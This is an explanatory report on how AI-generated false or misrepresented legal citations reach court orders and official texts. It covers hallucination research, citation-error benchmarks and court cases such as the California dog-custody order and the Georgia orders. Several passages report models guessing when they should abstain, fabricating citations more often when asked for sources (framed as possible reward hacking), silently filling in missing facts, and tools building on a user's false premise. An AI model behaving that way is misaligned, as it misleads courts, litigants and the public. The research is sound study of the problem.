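# How errors in AI-assisted documents enter rulings and regulations, and how careful AI models should be

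## How official bodies come to rely on what others write

Courts, regulators and governments base many of their decisions on documents others wrote. A judge reads briefs from both sides and may sign an order that one side's lawyer drafted. An agency writing a regulation reads comments from companies and the public, and a ministry may base a policy on a study it paid a consultancy to produce. Each of these papers is an *input document*. *Adoption* happens when an official body issues a statement from an input document as its own, and that body is the *adopting authority*.

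Many people now draft such documents with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The models write fluently, but some of what they write is false. A *hallucinated citation* is an AI-made reference to a source that does not exist, or whose name, location or quotation the model invented. A *misrepresented source* is harder to spot, because the source is real but does not support what the draft attributes to it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of court cases with AI hallucinations. The tracker, which can count only errors that somebody noticed, had recorded 2,203 cases by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the cases, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

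When a court notices an error in time, the result is mostly wasted effort and perhaps a fine. An error is a harder problem when nobody notices it until an official has signed the document, as when a California family court signed a dog-custody order that relied on invented case law.

### From draft to reliance

The process starts when someone asks a model for a draft, such as a motion to dismiss a claim, and the model writes an argument with citations. At this point the draft has no official status, and the user can delete it.

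Then a person signs and submits it. A lawyer's signature is a kind of guarantee. *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a set of training materials from the State Bar of California, quotes a 2025 opinion in which a California appeal court held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified". The other side's lawyers, the judge's law clerks or an agency's staff may check the document next. If they miss the error, the court or agency may adopt the passage that contains it.

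After that, the parties obey the result, lawyers quote it and officials cite it. This can happen quickly. In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion that misstated the outcomes of several precedents and quoted passages that those rulings did not contain. A lawyer in the case wrote to him about the errors and said that others had already cited the opinion as precedent in other actions, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A model's text can thus acquire *downstream authority*, an official weight it did not have in the conversation where it was written.

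Trust in a citation tends to grow as it passes from person to person, even if nobody checks it. The Daily Journal's *Citation laundering*, a commentary on the California dog case, describes each person in the chain accepting the citation because the previous person had. One of the lawyers told the appeal court that she thought the citations were reliable because they were already in the lower court's official record. More people have usually looked at a paper in a court record than at a blog post, so this rule of thumb isn't foolish, but it fails when everyone relies on it, because five people may then handle a citation without any of them looking it up.

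### Why authorities don't simply check everything

Official bodies rely on what others write partly because they are short of staff. A judge has a handful of law clerks and a long queue of cases, so having the winning side's lawyer draft a routine order saves time. The California appeal court acknowledged that trial courts "must often rely on the parties to prepare written orders", but insisted that judges still verify the citations. Fake citations make the shortage worse, and by the end of 2025 judges were complaining that the issue distracted them from the merits of their cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

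Courts in the United States and other common-law countries also expect each side to find the other's mistakes. In this *adversarial* system, the parties present the law and evidence, and the judge does not investigate the case independently. Each side has a strong motive to expose the other's false claims. A party who fails to object in time normally loses the right to raise the error on appeal (*forfeiture*), partly to make parties speak up while the trial court can still fix the error.

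The theory depends on an opponent who can and does check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that when filers skip verification, the work passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, who courts themselves say are badly placed to do it. Proving that a case does not exist can take longer than confirming one that does. Checking is hardest for people who represent themselves, because many have no subscription to the commercial databases that lawyers use.

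Agencies, by contrast, depend on outsiders because the law requires them to consider public comments. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must in most cases publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider the relevant material before it issues the final text. This process is called *notice-and-comment rulemaking*. Courts also require the agency to respond to significant comments. The comments, together with the studies and other evidence the agency had before it, form the *administrative record*, and a court that later reviews the rule ordinarily relies on that record instead of gathering its own evidence. The agency's duty depends on what a comment contains, so it cannot safely discard a substantial one merely because it reads as if a chatbot wrote it. No one is assigned to challenge the comments as opposing counsel would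 in court. A rival commenter may rebut a false claim, or the agency's staff may catch it, but the procedure doesn't guarantee either.

### Rulings, regulations and reports

What happens after adoption depends on the kind of document the authority issues.

A court ruling binds the parties to the case. If an appeal court publishes its opinion, lower courts must also follow its legal holding in later cases. Lawyers call this *binding precedent*. Other courts may find a trial judge's opinion persuasive, but they generally don't have to follow it. Even appeal opinions can conflict, and the Supreme Court of California's *Supreme Court Minutes* (2025) record an order that lets trial courts choose which side to follow when they do.

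A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under powers a legislature delegated to it. It applies to everyone within its scope, including people who never heard of the proceeding that produced it. It stays in force until the agency changes it, the legislature overrides it or a court sets it aside.

An official report serves as *persuasive evidence* and does not bind anyone. People believe its claims because a public body put its name to them and presumably looked into the matter first. Readers can disagree, but a report has no losing party with a right of appeal, so an error in it may meet less organised resistance than an error in a judgment.

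### Why a language model can write a fluent falsehood

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a large body of text, a stage known as *pretraining*. Some of its falsehoods come from falsehoods in that text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining would produce errors even if every training sentence were true.

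Language models learn spelling and grammar almost perfectly because the patterns recur millions of times. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, so a model can't work it out from its skill with English. The form of a legal citation is highly regular (a volume number, the abbreviated name of a law report, a page), but which case begins on that page is about as arbitrary as a birthday. A model can therefore get the form exactly right and the content wrong, and a reader who judges by form won't notice the error.

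Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by turning generation into a yes-or-no problem. Take an even mix of valid statements and random plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. Then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the rate at which it misclassifies statements in the mix as valid or invalid. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and those statements' share of the training distribution. For birthdays the ratio is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. That leaves the first term, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false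 ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The term δ is a weak form of *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is in its answers and how often they are right. When a calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to each of many answers, about 70% of them are correct. Calibration is useful but doesn't by itself keep falsehoods out of a brief. If a perfectly calibrated model prints citations in which it has only 30% confidence, about seven in ten will be wrong, and the brief won't show how low the model's confidence was.

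A model can keep the citation out by *abstaining*, which means declining to answer or to supply the claim, and saying so. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Developers do train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce falsehoods. But according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, most of the tests developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing is then an uncertain model's only chance of scoring, so selecting models on those tests favours guessing.

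*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens inside a model when it guesses. The researchers took ten fairly small open models and measured, before the first word of the reply, how strongly each leaned towards answering or towards a phrase such as "I don't know". The lean differed between answerable and unanswerable questions in every model, so the models had some information about which was which. Even so, they leaned towards answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in the earlier layers built up a push towards answering, and later components that pushed the other way were often too weak to reverse it. It is unclear whether the largest commercial models work the same way, though the researchers reproduced the gains from their proposed remedy on models of up to 35 billion parameters.

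Demir's study has a legal example of the same failure. Models are given a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, and must pick the holding for which the court cited it or choose "none of these". In one item, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar-sounding one from another case, and all six text-generating models picked it. But the model that picked wrong holdings least often across the whole test also declined to choose in 26.2% of the items that included the correct holding.

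### Three routes into an official text

The most familiar way for an error to reach an official body is in a document submitted by an outside party, such as a litigant, a lawyer or a member of the public commenting on a rule. In court, at least, an opponent sees the document before the judge decides.

Official bodies also rely on experts, whom a party may hire to give evidence or a government may commission to write a study. They turn to experts because they lack the necessary knowledge, which also makes them poorly equipped to catch the experts' mistakes. These mistakes can be in calculations as well as citations. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case summarised by Charlotin, who maintains a database of court decisions on AI hallucinations, a damages expert testified to having cross-checked calculations with Microsoft Copilot, but could not recall the prompts or explain how the tool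 reached its results. The court tried the calculation in Copilot, obtained different figures and refused to admit the AI-assisted evidence. A ministry that receives a commissioned report has no opposing party to prompt such a test.

The error can also start inside the authority, when its own staff use AI. There may then be no faulty input document for the parties to challenge, and they can first object only after the authority has published the false statement and made it official. Henry Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, explained in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a restraining order, and that his chambers had posted an early draft without the usual review and citation check. After the defendants pointed out the errors, Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from public view, partly so that nobody would cite it in future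 cases. An intern had used ChatGPT for the New Jersey opinion, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, and the litigants again found the mistakes.

Staff use of this kind is no longer unusual. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose. One in three allowed or encouraged AI use in their chambers, while about one in five formally banned it. Because only 22.3% of the judges replied, those with strong feelings for or against AI may be over-represented.

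### Admitted and inferred AI use

Wingate and Neals both confirmed that their staff had used AI. Many other cases are less clear, because readers can't tell from a false citation alone where it came from. People invented or garbled citations before language models existed, and Liu and colleagues point to a made-up one in a federal filing from 2009.

Charlotin's database records whether AI use was established or only implied. In *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton* (2024), the plaintiff's lawyer admitted using generative AI to draft a motion without checking the citations. In *Byrd v. Woodland Springs* (2024), a Texas appeal court faced with garbled references wrote that it could not tell whether the litigant had used ChatGPT or something similar. The California dog case falls between these two. Its central invented precedent reached the litigant through an online article, and it is unknown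 how that article was written. Her lawyer conceded only that AI tools might have supplied some of the other false details.

Courts can often leave open whether an error came from AI. When a Spanish lawyer cited nineteen non-existent judgments to the country's Constitutional Court and blamed a database, the court held that their origin made no difference because the lawyer had a duty to verify them. But the origin of an error matters a great deal for judging how AI models behave. If AI use is admitted, the case is direct evidence that a model's error reached a court. If AI use is only inferred, the error may have been a human mistake, so any account of a case has to state whether AI use was admitted or inferred.

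## How errors get into AI-assisted drafts

A citation in a legal brief contains several pieces of information, and a model can get any of them wrong. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the names identify the parties. The numbers give the volume of the Federal Reporter's second series (997), the page where the opinion begins (762), and the page of the relevant passage (767), which lawyers call the *pincite*. The parentheses give the court and the year. By citing the case, the lawyer also asserts that it supports the sentence the citation is attached to. The time needed to check these things ranges from seconds to an afternoon of reading.

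### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors that courts had discussed in real filings into five types. They don't record whether each filer admitted using AI, so AI use in the court examples below is an inference.

The easiest error to notice is a *non-existent citation*. In a Nevada case in 2025, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. A failed search strongly suggests that a citation is fake but doesn't prove it. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and found that about a tenth were missing from CourtListener, a large free database of US court opinions.

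In a citation with a *mismatched case name*, the name and the number belong to different cases. A Pennsylvania lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York decision. Someone who only checks that the number leads to a case will miss this error.

An *incorrect pincite* cites the right case but the wrong page. Liu and colleagues illustrate it by changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511". The damage is small if the supporting passage is three pages later. But a reader who finds nothing on page 511 can't tell whether the page number is wrong or the passage doesn't exist. Free copies of opinions also often lack the official page numbers.

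A *verbatim misquote* is a passage in quotation marks that does not appear in the cited opinion. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, as recognising courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". Those words aren't in the decision, but they sound right to anyone who knows the case because it is about a court's power to punish bad-faith conduct.

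The last type, *content misrepresentation*, is what the previous section called a misrepresented source. For example, a defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* (2007) for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the opinion does not discuss that question. The other four types are all hallucinated citations. One citation can contain several of these errors.

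A database lookup can't expose a misrepresented source, because every element of the citation is correct. Somebody has to read the opinion, and the error may be only a few words long. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, many of them deliberately false. Some false claims changed "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", credited the majority's holding to a dissenting judge, or added a plausible detail that the opinion never mentions, such as the length of a defendant's sentence. They then gave AI models each claim with the full opinion. The best model reached 97% accuracy, but models were worse at recognising missing support than contradictions. People may well have the same difficulty, since they can point to a sentence that contradicts a claim but have to read the whole opinion to establish that nothing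 supports it.

Lawyers encounter this error in ordinary research. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases, questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. A tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case for one side, but when the lawyer read the case, it did not support that side.

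### Errors that survive a citation check

A brief can pass all five checks and still mislead a judge, because a case that is real and accurately described may no longer be the law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. One of them, Lexis+ AI, presented *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*'s "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022.

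*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that a blog post, a dissent, an agency's FAQ page and a controlling statute justify different kinds of claims. A model that cites a dissent and describes it accurately still misleads the reader if the brief presents the dissent's position as the law.

Omissions are even harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to look up. A brief may cite ten real cases and leave out the one that decides the question the other way. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if they know of it and the other side hasn't disclosed it. A lawyer who leaves the research to a model may never learn of it. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests that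 the legal AI company Harvey ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings, relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points needlessly, an error that takes a lawyer who knows the case to spot.

Sometimes the error starts with the user. Magesh and colleagues asked Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI a question that misstated Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's position on same-sex marriage. She had joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising it. The tool did not correct the mistake and added further false information about the case.

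Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that this matters most for people without a lawyer, who are a party in roughly three-quarters of the civil cases filed in US state courts. These people often leave out decisive facts or start from a popular misconception about the law. A good lawyer would ask questions, but in an experiment by Yang and colleagues that Lou and Shin cite, models silently filled in missing facts and went on to an answer 41.1% of the time. The resulting draft may apply the law correctly to facts that nobody stated, and the person best placed to notice didn't know those facts mattered.

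### How often models invent citations

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate case citations. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of models, from an early GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, asking for documents like those in which courts had found AI errors. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, or about eleven per document if each model answered each prompt once. The researchers checked every citation in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted it as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its number.

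The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

Newer models also put more citations in each document and drew them from a wider range of cases. Half the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times in other opinions. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105 citations. Less familiar cases are harder for people to verify and probably harder for a model to reproduce accurately. But obscurity can't fully explain the later rise in errors, because GPT-4o cited unfamiliar cases and still had the lowest error rate.

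These figures could be too high in some respects and too low in others. Each of the eight models was once the default for free ChatGPT users, and the newest dates from late 2025. That suits a study of what self-represented litigants are likely to use, but it leaves out the stronger models that a law firm might pay for. The prompts imitated filings that had contained errors, so they may be harder than a typical request. But Liu and colleagues counted only the two most obvious types of error, so a citation to a real case passed as correct even if the quotation was false or the case didn't say what it was cited for.

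Later studies cover newer models but measure different things. *NitiBench+* (2026) put questions about Thai law to 33 models and checked every section they cited from memory against the statute book. The best models almost never invented a section, while GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, invented 14.9% of those it cited. Case law seems to be much harder to recall. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models for exact case citations without any search tool. Even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100, and the models usually named a specific wrong authority. The difference is probably because case citations are arbitrary and a country has far more judgments than statutes. Lawyers also quote the same statutory sections again and again.

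Giving a model a way to decline doesn't remove the problem. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi and European data protection law, every question came with a "no such article" or "unsure" option, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B still gave a fabricated answer 24% of the time. (The test counts a real but wrong article as a fabrication.)

As AI models invent fewer sources, misuse of real ones makes up a larger share of the remaining errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 5,140 citations to numbered legal provisions from 15 models. Only 1.6% of the citations were to provisions that did not exist, but 45.2% were to real provisions that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% of its citations correct. An AI model sorted the citations, and it agreed with a three-person legal team 91% of the time on whether an answer contained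 a wrong or invented citation.

Demir found something similar in US case law. When none of the holdings offered was right, the six text-generating models still picked one in 38% to 86% of items. He ran them at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones.

### What search tools changed

Many legal products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software fetches relevant documents from a database and the model writes its answer from them, so it does not have to rely on what it learned about a case in training. By 2024 LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on this basis.

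Magesh and colleagues tested that kind of claim on more than 200 legal questions, which they had registered in advance. The Lexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them. GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison, hallucinated more often. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

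The 17% figure isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' 1.23%, so we can't conclude from the two that the specialist tools were worse. Magesh and colleagues scored whole answers instead of single citations, and they counted any false statement of law as well as any false claim that a source supported a point. Checking only whether cases exist would miss most of what they were looking for.

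Their explanation for the errors still applies. Retrieval software searches for text that resembles the question, but a close match can come from the wrong state, predate a change in the law or concern an exception that doesn't apply. The model then writes a fluent answer from a real but irrelevant document. Retrieval is therefore better at preventing invented cases than misrepresented ones.

Newer models with search do better than the tools of 2024, at least at citing law that exists. *NitiBench+* found that all 13 proprietary models invented almost no legal sections once they had a search tool. The models with high rates of invented sections rarely or never used the tool. They included a group of small Thai models that invented up to 23.8% of the sections they cited. Errors still reach courts through specialist products. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes a federal appeal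 ruling of April 2026, *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### From one citation to a whole brief

A rate of 1.23% sounds low, but a judge receives whole briefs. If each citation has a probability p of being invented, and the errors are independent of each other, a brief with n citations contains at least one invention with probability

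1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If nobody checks the draft, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one citation error at a rate of 1.23% per citation, and about a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%. With 40 citations, the chances rise to about 39% and 93%. A model that cites more cases per document can therefore produce more briefs with errors even if its error rate per citation stays the same.

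Citation errors within a brief are probably correlated, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. The citations usually concern the same area of law, and models do worse in areas with little training text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies of academic references that found more fabrication on specialised topics. Invented citations may therefore cluster in briefs on subjects such as an obscure tax provision and be absent from briefs on famous constitutional questions.

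The citations in a draft also share a prompt, so an instruction such as "support every point with authority" affects all of them at once. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models and varied only the wording of the request. Some of the models were base models, which had only been pretrained, and the others had been trained further to follow instructions. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the base models, and the effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations did not have the same effect. The further training may reward answers that look well sourced, though Naboulsi notes that the models could also simply be following the request.

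If errors cluster like this and the average rate stays the same, fewer briefs contain invented citations, but those that do contain more of them. Suppose that GPT-5.1's errors all fell in a quarter of its briefs, at a rate of 26.3% per citation. The overall rate would still be 6.57%, but only about 25% of 20-citation briefs would contain an invention, instead of 74%, and those briefs would average about five each. In the most extreme case, where a brief's citations are either all invented or all real, only 6.57% of briefs would be affected.

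Fake citations are probably easier to catch when they cluster. Five fakes in a draft give a clerk five chances to find one, and a clerk who finds one will look up the other citations. A single fake among nineteen genuine citations is more likely to be missed.

### What the court records count

Charlotin's database shows how often courts notice AI hallucinations in legal filings. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives its total as 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly count has fallen through the year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, but 2026 still accounts for more cases than all earlier years together. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but the latest counts could still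 rise as he finds more decisions, and a court's decision can come months after the filing it discusses.

About 42% of the cases in the October figures that Demir cites involved misuse of a real authority. The true share is probably higher, since these errors are harder to expose than invented cases. Some may have come from lawyers rather than AI, because lawyers overstated precedents long before they had chatbots.

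Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill counted in the database on 12 October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. These counts don't show that self-represented people's AI-assisted filings are more likely to contain errors, because they may file more of them, or judges and opposing lawyers may check their papers with more suspicion. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) gives the same warning about a British collection, in which 64% of the entries concern litigants without a lawyer.

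Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI. The counts also depend on detection, so they can rise because more lawyers check citations, or fall because judges tire of writing about fake cases and ignore them. Charlotin includes only decisions that discuss the matter more than in passing, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

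Research papers allow a better measurement because their reference lists are open to anyone. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Journal review and preprint screening caught only a fraction of these. No one has audited court filings on that scale, and many of them can be read only for a fee or are spread across thousands of state courts. An invented case that a judge accepts without noticing therefore enters Charlotin's database only if someone finds it later and another decision discusses it.

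## How courts adopt errors from briefs and proposed orders

Before a false citation in a brief becomes part of a ruling, a judge usually has to decide which arguments are convincing and write out the reasons, often looking up cases along the way. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a federal court in Los Angeles, looking up the cases stopped the error. The court had appointed Michael Wilner as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case, and he had to rule on a dispute over evidence. In his May 2025 order, Wilner wrote that the authorities in the plaintiff's brief had left him "persuaded (or at least intrigued)". He searched for them, found that some did not exist, and realised how close he had come to putting them in an order.

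Two law firms had worked on that brief. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools, including Westlaw's CoCounsel and Google Gemini, to produce an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the text. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know AI had done the research and didn't ask. Nobody at either firm checked the research, and about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. When Wilner queried two of them, K&L Gates removed them and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen other errors still in it. Wilner struck the brief, refused the plaintiff's request and ordered the firms to pay the other side $31,100.

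A *proposed order* is a ruling that one side's lawyer drafts in the court's voice ("The Court finds..."). The other side may object to the wording, and the judge signs it with or without changes. The Volokh Conspiracy blog post *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* notes that some trial courts commonly require parties to write up decisions this way. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt the winning side's findings word for word, but held that such findings still count as the judge's own. A judge who signs a draft is therefore responsible for every citation in it, but has less reason to look them up than a judge writing from scratch.

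### From a Reddit article to a signed order

In 2024 Joan Pablo Torres Campos asked the San Diego family court for shared custody of Kyra, a dog that lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free. The California Court of Appeal's March 2026 opinion, which the State Bar of California reprints in its training materials, traces two invented precedents through the case documents.

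The main one, *Marriage of Twigg*, came from a Reddit article by the blogger Sassafras Patterdale, which described it as a "watershed" 1984 California Supreme Court decision that required courts to consider emotional well-being in custody disputes. The volume and page it cited are those of a criminal case, *People v. Mozingo*. A paralegal friend sent the article to Munoz, and Bonar heard about *Twigg* when someone read the article aloud at a family dinner.

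Bonar then wrote to Torres's lawyer to reject the request, citing *Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995). The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986 and concerns financial support for a husband with lupus. According to the appeal court, AI had apparently generated the 1995 version. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in her declaration, her written evidence to the family court, and asserted that it "applies to pet custody". Torres replied with a declaration that disputed some of Munoz's statements but did not question *Twigg*.

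A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge with both sides' agreement, heard the matter on 19 September 2024 and ruled against Torres. The commissioner then told Torres's lawyer to draft the order. The lawyer's draft cited *Twigg* and *Teegarden* as requiring the court to consider the parties' "well-being and stability". The commissioner approved it as an accurate record of the oral ruling.

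Torres did not provide a transcript of the hearing on appeal, so it is unclear whether the commissioner had mentioned the two cases or the lawyer had added them from the other side's papers. Munoz's declaration cited only *Twigg*, so *Teegarden* probably came from Bonar's letter or the hearing. Either way, comparing the draft with the oral ruling could not have shown that the cases did not exist.

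Torres appealed but filed no opening brief, and in August 2025 the appeal court dismissed his case. When he asked the court to revive it, Bonar cited both invented cases to argue that the appeal raised nothing new, and the court refused. In a second request, about a year after the hearing, his side pointed out for the first time that the cases did not exist. Bonar called the accusation "baseless" and blamed the other lawyer's research. She also supplied two more volume-and-page references for *Twigg* and an exact date of decision, all false. The court revived the appeal and ordered her to produce a copy of the opinion, and she then admitted that there was none.

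Bonar explained that she had trusted the family court's record and had also thought she had to defend the order as written. But *Twigg* had entered that record through her own side's papers, so she was relying on the court for a case it had got, directly or indirectly, from her.

### Why the appeal court left the order in place

The appeal court agreed with Torres that the family court had made an error. Judges have discretion over who keeps a pet, and an appeal court steps in only if they abuse it. Basing a decision on a mistaken view of the law counts as abuse, and the court had "no difficulty" in applying that rule to a decision based on made-up cases. It was concerned that two supposed precedents about the parties' well-being may have affected how much weight the commissioner gave that factor. It did not hold that well-being was the wrong thing to consider, and it accepted that the commissioner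 might have reached the same result from real law.

The court affirmed the order anyway, because Torres had forfeited the point. His own lawyer had drafted the text, submitted it and raised no objection before the commissioner signed. She had a duty to verify every citation in it, no matter who had first supplied it. The court could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined, because that would in effect have excused her breach of duty.

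There is a good case for forfeiture. Without it, a lawyer who spots a fake precedent in the other side's papers could say nothing, wait for the ruling, and reveal the fake only if the client lost. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Torres's lawyer did this, but appeal judges can rarely prove what a lawyer knew, so it is easier for them to ask whether the lawyer could have objected. Objecting would also have taken little effort, and the court was confident that the family court would have avoided the error if anyone had mentioned it.

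But forfeiture treats the error as Torres's complaint, which he could lose by raising it too late. The court itself described a much broader harm. It wrote that reliance on fake cases damages the integrity of the outcome and public confidence in the courts. That harm is no smaller when the losing side's lawyer was careless. The consequences were also oddly distributed. Torres lost his appeal because of his lawyer's failure, while Munoz, whose side had introduced *Twigg*, kept her victory. Bonar had to pay $5,000, but that was for what she had filed in the appeal court. The court imposed no penalty on the lawyer who drafted the order.

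Forfeiture seems more convincing here as a way to assign blame than as a reason to keep the order. The appeal court could have sent the case back for a decision based on real law and made the lawyers pay for the wasted time. Lawyers would still have had some reason to speak up, but less, because a lawyer who stayed silent on purpose would get the second hearing they wanted.

It is also unclear how widely the ruling applies. The court called the circumstances "highly unusual", and few losing parties draft the order against themselves. But it held that Torres had forfeited the point by inaction as well as by drafting the text, and it relied on an earlier case in which a party lost an objection by repeatedly failing to challenge the wording of a proposed order. If later courts emphasize the inaction, a litigant could lose the right to complain merely by not checking an opponent's citations,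 which must happen far more often than a losing party drafting the order.

### Three orders in Georgia

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case that the Georgia Court of Appeals decided in June 2025, the trial court had relied on two non-existent cases in an order that the husband's side had apparently written. The order denied Nimat Shahid's request to reopen the case. She had moved to Texas after separating from her husband, who obtained the divorce after notifying her only by publication, a method for spouses who cannot be found. She argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

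According to the order, the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, prepared it. She had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The trial judge did not catch them, but Shahid pointed them out in her appeal brief. Lynch did not address the point in her reply, and 11 of the reply's 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. She cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote that the court could only speculate that AI was involved, and made no finding about who, "or what", had put the cases in the order.

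The husband also argued that the appeal court could not review the ruling because Shahid had supplied no transcript of the hearing. A missing transcript usually defeats an appeal of this kind, because appeal judges presume that the trial court followed the law. The lack of a transcript had defeated Torres's other argument in California, about the legal test for pet custody. But the Georgia court held that Shahid had rebutted the presumption by showing that the cited cases did not exist, which anyone could confirm from the order and a law library. It vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose.

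The California judges cited *Shahid* with approval but reached the opposite result. The cases differ mainly in who drafted the order, since Shahid was challenging one that her opponent had apparently written.

Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. In September 2025, the trial court refused in an order that a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely prepared. Justice Land (2026) recounts in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* that at a hearing in March 2026, the justices of the Georgia Supreme Court asked Leslie whether her draft had contained the order's suspect citations. She said that she did not believe so and that the order had been revised. The justices pointed out that the same cases were in her brief to the trial court. Nine days after the hearing, she admitted that she had used AI to draft both the briefs and the order and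 had not verified the citations it produced.

The justices had listed nine bad citations in the order. Leslie then found twelve more in her trial court briefs and said that those cases did not support what she had cited them for. One of the twelve appears not to exist, and the justices found another bad citation that she had missed. Both were also in the order, which brings its total to at least eleven. The state's highest court had ordered the prosecutor to explain herself, and she still missed an error on a second look.

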